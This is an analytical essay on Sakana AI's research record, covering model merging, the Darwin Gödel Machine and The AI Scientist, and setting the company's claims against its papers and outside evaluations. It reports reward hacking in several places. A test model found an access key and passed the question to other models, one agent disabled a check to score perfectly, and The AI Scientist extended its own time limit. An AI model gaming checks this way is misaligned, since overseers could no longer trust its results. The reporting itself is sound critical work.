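# Sakana AI's research record: influence, bold claims and the evidence

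## What Sakana AI is and why its record is disputed

Sakana AI is an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo, founded in July 2023 by David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito. It is best known for The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine-learning papers from first idea to finished manuscript, and for programs that improve their own code. It also sells AI products and works for Japanese banks and the defence ministry. Researchers disagree about how significant its results are, and much of the dispute is about how the company announces them.

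Ha, the chief executive, led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo and before that ran interest rates trading for Goldman Sachs in Japan. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design that today's language models are based on. Ito, the chairman, began in Japan's foreign ministry and later held executive posts at the online marketplace Mercari and at Stability AI, according to Sakana AI's published biographies.

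The largest AI laboratories have made much of their progress by using bigger models, more data and more computing power. Ha is taking a different route. "Intelligence emerges from constraints", he told a company symposium in October 2026, according to the edited transcript that Sakana AI released. He argues that evolution produced brains under scarcity, so a laboratory in a country with limited resources should look for methods that do more with less. The company also wants many models to work together, much as a school of fish moves as one body although each fish follows simple rules. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish. Jones has publicly questioned whether scaling up the Transformer, which he helped invent, will be enough to reach human-level general intelligence. Sakana AI (2026) recounted his doubts when it presented its Frontier Intelligence Group, whose staff work on long-shot ideas.

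### How the methods work

A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and used as a base for other systems. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses or values.

Model merging avoids most of that work. It combines the weights (the learned numbers inside a model) or whole layers of existing models into a new model, with little or no further training. Sakana uses evolutionary search to choose among the enormous number of possible combinations. This method varies and recombines a set of candidates, scores the results, keeps the best and repeats the process. The candidates can also be programs, in which case a language model usually varies them by rewriting the code.

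An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it and act on the result. An orchestrator is a model that sends parts of a task to other models and combines their answers. A CUDA kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on an Nvidia graphics processor.

The first version of The AI Scientist (v1, 2024) starts from code templates written by people, while v2 (2025) doesn't use them. Sakana and its partners also built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that grades papers. When Sakana says a paper passed peer review, the kind of review matters, because workshops, which are side events at conferences, have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference.

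Nearly all of this depends on a score, and a search that is good at raising a score is also good at finding flaws in how it is measured. Raising the score through such a flaw, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. Ha gives an example from his early days in the field, when he was training a simulated two-legged robot to walk. With limits on the robot's size and energy, the search produced a small, insect-like walker, but without them it produced a giant with no brain that fell over towards the exit. Ha tells the story as an argument for constraints, but it also illustrates why somebody has to check what such a search finds.

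### Research and products

Sakana AI has drawn up its own list of its self-improvement work, and the company's Sakana AI blog index covers most of the rest. The main items are:

- **March 2024:** Evolutionary Model Merge, an automatic search for good ways to merge open models.
- **August 2024:** The AI Scientist v1.
- **February 2025:** the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels.
- **March 2025:** a workshop paper by The AI Scientist v2 passes human review.
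- **May 2025:** the Continuous Thought Machine, a neural network that computes with the timing of its neurons.
- **May 2025:** the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.
- **September 2025:** ShinkaEvolve, open-source software for evolving programs.
- **December 2025:** ALE-Agent wins a programming contest against 804 human participants.
- **March 2026:** *Nature* publishes the AI Scientist paper, and the public gets a chatbot, Sakana Chat.
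- **June 2026:** the Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Lab.
- **2026:** Sakana Marlin, a research assistant and the company's first commercial product, and Sakana Fugu, an orchestrator.
- **September 2026:** Jürgen Schmidhuber joins as chief scientific advisor.
- **October 2026:** a plan to pretrain the company's own language models, under the provisional name Sawara.
- **November 2026:** a defence and intelligence subsidiary, Sakana Defense.

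Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM, a neural network that dominated language processing before the Transformer, and wrote the 2018 paper *World Models* with Ha. He also proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a paper by Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, offers a more feasible version, which evolves and tests variants of an agent.

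Recursive self-improvement is the same idea at a larger scale. AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. The RSI Lab plans four phases. The first is models built for agents, and the second is automated research with The AI Scientist. In the third, agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. In the fourth, countries and institutions with modest computing budgets build powerful systems of their own. The company hopes the technology will lead to this last phase but has not shown that it will.

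The Sawara plan fits poorly with what the company told investors. In its Series B announcement, updated in April 2026, Sakana AI contrasted its methods with "training yet another large foundation model from scratch" and argued that Japan should concentrate on post-training. Six months later its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, announced models built from scratch. He said that data, recipes and software had become easier to get, and that a company that controls the whole model can fit it to its own tools and do broader self-improvement research. Pretraining of a small version was to begin in December 2026, with a release in spring 2027 if all goes well. His reasons seem reasonable, but the plan makes Sakana look more like the laboratories it set out to differ from.

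### Money

After a seed round of $30 million, the company raised about $200 million in September 2024 from New Enterprise Associates, Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital, Nvidia and many Japanese banks and industrial groups. In November 2025 it announced another 20 billion yen ($135 million), as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI lands $135M on $2.635B valuation to accelerate frontier research* (2025). By April 2026 that round had grown to 32 billion yen ($200 million), at a valuation of about $2.7 billion, and the company had raised about $412 million in total. The backers included Google, Citi and In-Q-Tel, the US government's strategic investment body.

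Sakana AI is now turning from a research lab into a vendor. Its sales team started in earnest only in September 2026, according to the company's *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026). Jiji Press reported in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) that the company was preparing a stock market listing, possibly in both Japan and the United States, and that its technology was a candidate for use in Japan's Self-Defense Forces systems.

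### The case for Sakana

Supporters say that Sakana AI, a small laboratory, saw early where the field was going and published what it had. In *Announcing Our Series A*, from 2024, the company took pride in "setting the trend in AI development". Akiba said at the symposium that "many groups have followed" since the company published The AI Scientist in 2024. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in the company, contrasted it with laboratories that use the same techniques as everyone else and wrote that "Sakana AI is showing the path to innovation". His praise is weak evidence because he had a financial interest. It is somewhat stronger evidence that academic groups have been willing to put their names to the work. Clune's group has done so, and others at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT have collaborated on self-improvement projects.

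Supporters also credit the company with candour about limits, and JFinBench gives them some evidence. Released in November 2026 with its data and code, it tests language models on 321 questions from Japanese financial exams. Sakana AI also described an early trial that had gone wrong because the test environment contained an access key for other AI models and lacked the diagrams that one tax question needed. One model under test found the key and called other models 59 times, at one point handing over the question itself to be solved. The company excluded this trial from the published scores. For the real runs, it checked the logs of all 11,556 attempts and gave zero to the eight that had consulted the answers.

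Robert Lange, a Sakana researcher who works on The AI Scientist, was also frank about his own specialty. He said at the symposium that many automated research systems are "a bit like hyperparameter tuning on steroids". Hyperparameter tuning is the routine adjustment of a program's settings to raise its score. Lange said such systems can rewrite code but do not explore a range of ideas as human researchers do.

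### The case against

The main complaint is that the company's headline claims go further than its papers. Four months before Lange's talk, in its announcement of the RSI Lab, the company described The AI Scientist as "capable of fully automated, open-ended scientific discovery". In the same announcement, it credited ALE-Agent's contest win partly to "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a great deal of computing power while the system works on a problem. Further down, it said the agent won by learning from failure, "not by burning more inference". The second explanation suits a company that sells efficiency. The win is real, and its stated computing cost of $1,300 was not extremely high, but a reader who saw only the second explanation would be misled about how the agent won.

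Critics also object that outsiders end up checking the company's claims. They most often cite the AI CUDA Engineer. Soon after its launch, outside programmers found faults in the advertised speedups. The company then admitted the mistake and followed up on it. Sakana AI's blog index lists a Japanese item from that period whose headline translates roughly as "Sakana's paper mistake: the CEO on jumping the gun and AI's cheating problem", and a later post reports on work towards a sturdier benchmark.

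Sakana also has a financial motive for making bold announcements. They help a company raise capital, which Sakana has been doing for most of its existence. Palazzolo, Osawa and Roof noted in *OpenAI's Japanese Rival Sakana in Talks to Raise Capital* that one set of funding talks came months after Ha had said publicly that the company would be profitable within a year. Most AI laboratories have the same motive, and it does not show that Sakana's claims are false.

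Some of the scepticism is about the strategy itself. The journalist Carolin Riethmüller wrote in *AIs that program themselves* that it was "questionable" whether self-improvement would offset the advantage of the largest data centres, and that many AI companies were already experimenting with the idea.

Both sides can cite one passage in the RSI Lab announcement. Sakana AI wrote that it had seen failures first-hand during two years of building self-improving systems. Evolutionary loops had drifted away from the conditions they were meant for, and agents had found ways around their constraints. The company also listed "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment", and called these failures "the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement". This is an unusually direct admission from a company that sells the technology. It also weakens the company's other evidence.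 The announcement presents a benchmark gain by the Darwin Gödel Machine as a milestone, but it does not identify which systems failed, so readers cannot tell whether the Darwin Gödel Machine was among them.

Riethmüller reported that the lab promised to publish openly, including negative results, and to build verifiable safety mechanisms into its self-improvement loops. Sebastian Risi, who works on the lab's robotics research, described one such mechanism at the symposium. It is a fixed "gate" that accepts a change only if the gain recurs across evaluations, has statistical support and carries over to tasks kept out of the search. Such tests would catch many of the failures the lab listed if the held-out tasks resemble real use.

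The two sides disagree mostly about facts: whether people outside the company have adopted its methods and got results with them, what The AI Scientist has achieved and how much of that it did without human help, and whether independent measurements confirm Sakana's performance figures.

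## What others took from the model merging and self-improvement papers

By early 2024, enthusiasts were combining free language models into new ones, and these merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People chose which models to combine, and in what proportions, mostly by intuition. Sakana's first well-known result, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), automated that choice with an evolutionary search.

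### How evolutionary merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models with the same design, the merged model's weights are

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one particular weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.8 in the second. With λ = 0.25, the merged weight is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The same sum applies to each of the billions of other weights.

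Simply averaging language models' weights can work badly because the changes that each model learned interfere with one another. Newer methods start from models that share an ancestor and subtract the ancestor's weights from each, which leaves only what later training changed. TIES discards the smallest changes, and where models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the stronger direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Someone still has to decide how much of each model's changes to keep and how heavily to count them.

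Akiba and colleagues chose the settings with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. It tries a batch of settings near its current estimate, scores the resulting models and moves the estimate towards the settings that scored best. The team merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all descended from the open model Mistral 7B. Each had two settings, so the search covered only six numbers. A merged model's score was the share of 1,069 mathematics problems, translated into Japanese, that it solved. After 1,000 trials the team kept the best model. The team also tried giving different groups of layers their own settings, but this brought no notable improvement.

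Sakana's other method keeps the weights unchanged and changes the route that text takes through the layers. After a layer of model A, the text might go to a layer of model B. Sakana arranged the layers of two models in order, 64 in total, repeated the sequence three times and used a search to choose which of the 192 slots to switch on. The search also chose a scaling factor for each jump, because a layer can fail on inputs that differ from those it was trained on. The two methods can be combined by first mixing weights and then routing between the merged model and one of its sources.

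The final test had 250 new problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Japanese source model | 9.6% |
| Mathematics source model (WizardMath) | 18.4% |
| Mathematics source model (Abel) | 30.0% |
| All three merged with DARE and TIES, no search | 35.2% |
| Best fine-tuned source model | 43.2% |
| Evolved layer routing | 36.4% |
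| Evolved weight mixing | 52.0% |
| Both evolved methods | 55.2% |
| GPT-3.5, for reference | 50.4% |
| GPT-4, for reference | 78.8% |

Much of the rise from 30.0% to 55.2% reflects a gain in Japanese rather than in mathematical ability. WizardMath solved 83.2% of the problems on an English test of the same kind. In a larger pair of models, Akiba and colleagues found that the English one sometimes reasoned correctly but in the wrong language, and sometimes misunderstood the question. The merge made an existing skill usable in Japanese without further training, which is valuable. The model with evolved weights also did better at general Japanese, averaging 70.5 on a set of Japanese language tests, against 66.1 for its Japanese source.

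The clearest evidence for the value of the search itself comes from two models built from the same three source models with the same merging techniques. The model with settings chosen by the search scored 52.0%, while the one with settings from a popular guide scored 35.2%. An expert tuning those settings by hand might have closed some of the gap.

Averaging, TIES, DARE and stacking layers from different models were in use before Sakana's paper. Sakana added an automatic search for the merging recipe, applied it to models with very different skills, and searched over routes through the layers.

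### Who uses evolutionary merging

The main merging tool, mergekit, comes from the American company Arcee. According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), people have used it to merge thousands of models, but that figure covers every method in the toolkit, so it is weak evidence of Sakana's influence. Mergekit's later addition of evolutionary merging is better evidence. Sakana AI (2024) reported in a January 2025 update, posted the day the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that both mergekit and Optuna Hub, a collection of optimisation software, had implemented the method. This shows that outside developers adopted it, but not how many people use it.

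Although merging avoids training, outside researchers found that testing every candidate in the search takes a lot of computation. Sakana's experiment ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems, which required more than a million answers from a language model. *Mergenetic* (2025), which presents a rival library, criticizes mergekit for offering only one evolutionary algorithm and requiring the full set of test questions for each candidate, which often made the search impractical on consumer hardware. *MERGE³* (2025) reduces the testing by estimating a model's ability from a small sample of questions, a method borrowed from educational testing.

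*Model Merging* (2026) puts the saving at a factor of 50, credits evolutionary merging with "models of unprecedented quality" and describes the original cost as "potentially excluding the very users it was meant to empower". Because *Model Merging* presents MERGE³ as its own framework and Mergenetic includes the same estimators, the three works are better counted as one line of follow-up research than as three separate endorsements. Still, they come close to an independent test. The researchers merged a mathematics model with models for three languages and got 10–20% higher accuracy in each language than standard merging gave. The basic finding, that searching for a merging recipe beats using a standard one, seems to hold up when other researchers test it.

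There is less evidence of use in released models. Akiba and colleagues point to the image generator EvoSDXL, a second version of their Japanese image-description model, and EvoUkiyoe, which makes pictures in the style of Japanese woodblock prints. Sakana made all three. The company has also continued the research with *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025). In one experiment, the paper evolves a network of only 19,210 weights from scratch, so merging partly takes the place of training.

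Sakana AI no longer features merging prominently when it describes itself. Its company profile names The AI Scientist, orchestrators, the Namazu language models for Japan and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some product may still contain merged weights, but the profile doesn't suggest that the business depends on them. Fugu, an orchestrator, still combines models, but without changing their weights.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

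With merging, Sakana searched for better combinations of models, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) searches for better software to put around a model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the DGM with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They never retrained the agent's language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so every gain came from changes to the surrounding code.

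The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting one. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
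4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents go on to 200.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The rule for picking parents occasionally selects weak agents. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no working offspring gets a weight of 0.5, which drops to 0.1 if it has four working offspring. An agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring still gets about 0.05. This helped in the main experiment, where two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

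After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must repair real faults in Python projects so that hidden tests pass, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent improved through sensible engineering, learning to view part of a file instead of the whole thing, replace a single passage of text, and pick the best of several attempted repairs. Its final SWE-bench score matched the best open agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but closed commercial systems did better.

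Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with a part removed. Without the archive, each agent could only build on the latest one, and the SWE-bench score reached just 23.0%. A version that kept the archive but had the original agent make all the edits reached 39.0%, and one that always chose the highest scorer as the parent reached 39.7%.

The simpler version's 39.0% result, which usually gets too little attention, means that 19 of the 30 points gained did not require agents to get better at improving themselves. Self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for the other 11. The full system cost about $22,000 to run, against roughly $10,000 for the simpler version. The full system's advantage is probably not due to chance. On Polyglot, where the team ran it three times, it averaged 40.7% on a subset of tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the simpler version scored 28.0%.

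The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. When the team switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The same swap on Polyglot produced hardly any gain, with 36.8% against 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as signs of general improvement, but only the first is convincing.

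Test answers may also have leaked into the agent's code, because o1 was given the hidden tests for the failed tasks when it proposed improvements. The team inspected the code and found no sign of memorised answers. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score, which is some evidence against a leak because it had not been evolved on that benchmark. In a separate experiment, the team disclosed, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

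### Successors

The most useful response came from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) built on the DGM's published code and tested one of the DGM's main assumptions, that an agent which is better at coding tasks will also be better at producing improved agents. The paper found only a weak link, with some mediocre agents having more successful descendants than some high scorers.

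They therefore judged an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Suppose an agent solves 3 of 10 tasks and its two offspring solve 6 and 7 of 10. The DGM would rate the parent at 30%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools all 30 attempts and rates it at 16 out of 30, or 53%. With 2.38 times less processor time, this system reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the better of the two older systems reached 53.3%. That difference is only two tasks, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. Jürgen Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, which came out before he joined Sakana.

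A second limitation is that the DGM cannot change the step in which o1 proposes improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step part of the code the agent can rewrite. The resulting system did about as well as the DGM on coding and also improved at reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics. Some of what it learned about improving agents in two of these areas then helped in a third. The team cautions that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", a caveat that applies at least as strongly to the DGM.

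*Hyperagents* came out of Meta, but its first author, Jenny Zhang, was also a first author of the DGM paper, and Jeff Clune worked on both. The paper shows that a large company was willing to support the idea, but not that a separate group had adopted it.

Other 2026 work has continued the series. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents with each other to guide the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) covers ways to judge a code change before paying to run it, and it lists results of up to 78.3% on the 60-task set. These systems use different language models, and a newer model can raise the score by itself, so the rise from 50% to 78% is not necessarily progress in self-improvement.

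### Citations and use

Citation counts don't distinguish between very different kinds of influence. Wang and colleagues ran the DGM, reused its code and corrected one of its assumptions, while *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions it in a short history of the field. Each counts as one citation, as does *Hyperagents*, in which two of the DGM's authors cite themselves. For a paper this recent, a high count mainly shows that researchers in a busy field know about it. Whether people have run its code or beaten its results is a better test of its usefulness.

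The DGM was one of several self-improving agents developed around the same time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first practical Gödel machine built on foundation models. The paper also credits Gödel Agent (2024), from Peking University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, as the first agent framework of this type, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) as the first coding agent to edit its entire code. SICA came out a month before the DGM and improved from 17% to 53% on its own sample of SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both systems and say that they added the archive, which lets the DGM build on weaker agents. Their comparison runs suggest that this addition matters.

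### ShinkaEvolve and the programming contests

*ShinkaEvolve* applies a similar search to ordinary programs, which language models rewrite. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested it on circle packing, competition mathematics, programming contests and the training of language models. Sakana AI emphasises that it can work with as few as 150 attempts on one kind of problem. The software is free to use, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

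A team that included Takuya Akiba used ShinkaEvolve in the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, an annual competition that allows any tools. The task was to map an unknown maze with as few queries as possible. The team turned the clues into a large logical formula and used a standard solver to find a maze that satisfied it. The solver was too slow on big mazes, so they had ShinkaEvolve rewrite the code that built the formula. Akiba (2025) reports that this took 320 trials and cost about $60, and that the solving time on a maze of 24 rooms fell from 127 seconds to 13. The new code was faster because it worked out which rooms were connected before deciding which doors connected them. The team later applied the same idea by hand to another problem.

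The team won the contest. Akiba calls ShinkaEvolve's contribution significant but credits his teammates with the strategy, the original code and much else, so it would be wrong to call this a victory for an AI system.

ALE-Agent's win in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 is better evidence of what a system can do by itself. In these contests, run by the Japanese company AtCoder, entrants compete to find the best approximate answer to a problem whose perfect answer is out of reach. Outsiders wrote the problem and scored the entries, and hundreds of people competed, so Sakana could not choose a convenient test or a weak opponent, as a laboratory can when it evaluates its own work. But this was one contest, and the win shows skill at this type of problem more than a general ability to do research.

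### Did Sakana shift the industry?

Sakana AI wrote in its announcement of the RSI Lab that its research had "systematically shifted the industry" from hand-designed methods to evolutionary loops that run by themselves. The dates make this hard to accept. Sakana was early, but others had already begun this work. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model to evolve programs and found new mathematical results, appeared in *Nature* in early 2024, before Sakana's merging paper. An earlier project, Evolution through Large Models, used language models to mutate code. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor to FunSearch, came out in May 2025, the same month as the DGM and four months before ShinkaEvolve.

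Much of the credit also belongs to universities. LLM-Squared, from 2024, was a collaboration with Oxford and Cambridge in which a language model repeatedly proposed and refined methods for training other language models on human preferences. According to Sakana, one of these methods, DiscoPOP, matched the best existing ones. Digital Red Queen, in which programs evolve by fighting each other inside a simulated computer, was joint work with MIT. Four of the DGM paper's five authors, including Zhang and Clune, were at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Toronto, and two of those four also had posts at Sakana. The fifth, Robert Lange, was only at Sakana. The funding the paper acknowledges came mainly from Canadian public bodies and foundations. By contrast, evolutionary merging and ShinkaEvolve were Sakana's own work.

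Sakana has a good case that it has influenced research. Arcee put Sakana's merging method into a widely used tool, other academics greatly reduced the compute it needs, and the DGM became a system that later groups try to beat. Showing that Sakana has shifted an industry would take evidence that companies build their models or products differently because of its work, and the announcement doesn't give any.

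## The AI Scientist: the claims, the tests and the replies

Sakana AI made its boldest claim in August 2024, when it introduced The AI Scientist as "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". It put the cost at about $15 a paper and said that the system's built-in reviewer graded papers with "near-human accuracy". The announcement also said that the system could implement its own ideas wrongly, compare them unfairly with older methods, and misjudge which of two numbers was larger. When one experiment hit its time limit, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

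### How the system works

The template for v1 is a small working program that trains a model and plots the results. A language model proposes changes to it, rates each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to discard ideas that already exist. A coding assistant called Aider then edits the template and runs up to five experiments in a row, trying up to four times to repair any that crash. The system writes a paper from its notes and plots, adds references, and passes the manuscript to the Automated Reviewer.

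*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works without a template. It starts from a broad topic, searches the literature while forming ideas, and writes its own code. It also replaces the single line of experiments with a branching tree. It runs several experiments at once, repairs some of those that crash, and refines the most promising of the rest. The system first gets a prototype working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next. Another model, which can read images, checks the figures.

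### What the first version produced

The technical report on v1 was more modest than the launch post. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) referred to "medium-quality papers" and compared the system to an early-career researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked. In one test on diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators, the system turned 51 ideas into 38 papers for about $250. The Automated Reviewer gave them an average score of 3.82, while papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 6. The best of the 38 scored 6. In another paper, the system reported a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement.

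An outside evaluation by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, was harsher. They tested v1 on a topic they chose themselves, which was how to reduce the energy used by recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). They wrote a template around a simple algorithm and a public set of film ratings, and supplied two starting ideas, to which the system added ten.

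The AI Scientist labelled all 12 ideas as novel, although several were well known. Beel's group had already published one of the two starting ideas, e-fold cross-validation, under that name, in papers that Semantic Scholar lists. Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its coding errors. Some of the others ran but made no sense. The e-fold experiment was meant to try four values of a setting but used the same one every time. In another, the system claimed to have saved energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

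The seven resulting manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a leftover placeholder reading "Conclusions Here".

The cost claim held up better. The seven papers cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each, and Beel and colleagues considered $15 realistic for more complex work. But people spent 15 hours writing the template and about ten more on ideas and on checking and refining results, or roughly 3.5 hours per paper. Installation took another five hours, so "fully automatic" was an exaggeration. The evaluators compared the output to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They also called the system "a significant leap forward in research automation", estimated that it worked 3 to 11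 times faster than a person, and expected later systems to overcome most of its faults.

Their test was small, with one dataset and one template, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not the best model for the task. In Sakana's diffusion test, GPT-4o finished only 16 papers from 51 ideas, compared with 38 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluation therefore probably understates what v1 could do at its best. But the failed experiments were not due to chance, since Sakana's own results with GPT-4o were at least as bad.

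Two months after the evaluation appeared, v2 removed the need for a template, one of the main complaints. Weak citations and a lack of rigour remained, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledged.

### The workshop test

Sakana also tested v2 with human reviewers by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, focuses on negative results and unexpected failures. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

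One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record.

The paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalised a network when its internal representation changed a lot from one step of the input to the next. It did not help, but the reviewers liked the clear explanation of why. Sakana's team later examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the network had already seen many of the problems it was tested on. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions this. One of those reviewers chose a confidence rating that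 means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

Nobody edited the code, results or text, but people chose what to submit. The team had the system generate about 20 ideas, changed the instructions to get more practical ones, generated about 20 more, and picked three. It then ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues compared this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. The comparison is fair for what they set out to test, which was whether the system can write an acceptable paper at all. But the test doesn't show how often the system succeeds, which matters more to anyone who wants to use it.

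The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had an independent 70% chance, the probability of at least one being accepted would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. One acceptance out of three is therefore unremarkable at this venue, even before allowing for the selection. Three papers are also too few to show that the system was worse than the human entrants. The result was new in 2025 because a machine had written an ordinary workshop paper.

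Sakana was open about much of this at the time. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reported that two of the three papers had failed and that none met the team's own bar for the main conference. It also said that the organisers had skipped the final stage of review, when they could in theory have rejected the paper. Its account of the human role was less complete. It mentioned that people had chosen the topic and the three papers, but not that they had earlier chosen among the ideas.

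Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) filled that gap in their *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They wrote that they had "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", and gave the 70% acceptance rate in the abstract. They concluded that the system could not yet meet the standard of top conferences, or even consistently meet that of workshops, but added that the organisers would in all likelihood have accepted the submitted paper.

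The company's post about the *Nature* paper left out the number of papers submitted, the acceptance rate and the human selection. Sakana AI did list weaknesses, including naive ideas and inaccurate citations, but also said that the AI-written paper had "scored higher than 55% of human-authored papers". Three months later, in the RSI Lab announcement, it again described the system as capable of fully automated discovery. Sakana's publicity goes further than its papers, as critics say, but the company did not conceal the limits, which are disclosed in the *Nature* paper.

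### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

Human reviewers have graded very few of the system's papers, so most of the evidence about their quality comes from the Automated Reviewer. Lu and colleagues checked it against ICLR's acceptance decisions. The fairest test uses papers from 2025, which the underlying model cannot have seen in training. The team compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees to see how often the committees agreed.

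| | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

A false positive is a paper the reviewer accepts but the conference rejected, and a false negative is one the reviewer rejects but the conference accepted. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejects. It is (0.83 + 0.48) / 2 for the Automated Reviewer and (0.48 + 0.83) / 2 for people. Both come to 0.655, which rounds to 0.66.

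Given 100 papers that deserve acceptance and 100 that don't, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 52 of the bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 48 and 17. Human reviewers therefore miss many good papers, but the Automated Reviewer accepts about three times as many bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the more worrying mistake for a system that can produce hundreds of them.

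The *Nature* paper also presents the Automated Reviewer's higher F1 score as an advantage. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. It gives no direct credit for rejecting bad papers, so it tends to favour a lenient reviewer. In the 2025 sample, where about 44% of the papers had been successful, a program that accepted everything would score 0.61, only a little below the Automated Reviewer's 0.67.

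The human and machine figures also come from different conferences and years, so they are not strictly comparable. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no better data exist. Sakana AI was less careful in its post, writing that the reviewer "matches human performance" and quoting a balanced accuracy of 69%, which was measured on older papers that may have been in the model's training data.

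In 2024 an earlier version of the Automated Reviewer had a false positive rate of 0.31, which Lu and colleagues thought left room for improvement. But the reviewer has not always been lenient. When Beel and colleagues gave v1's reviewer ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including at least four that conferences had accepted. Ten papers is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the reviewer's standards depend heavily on the version and the papers.

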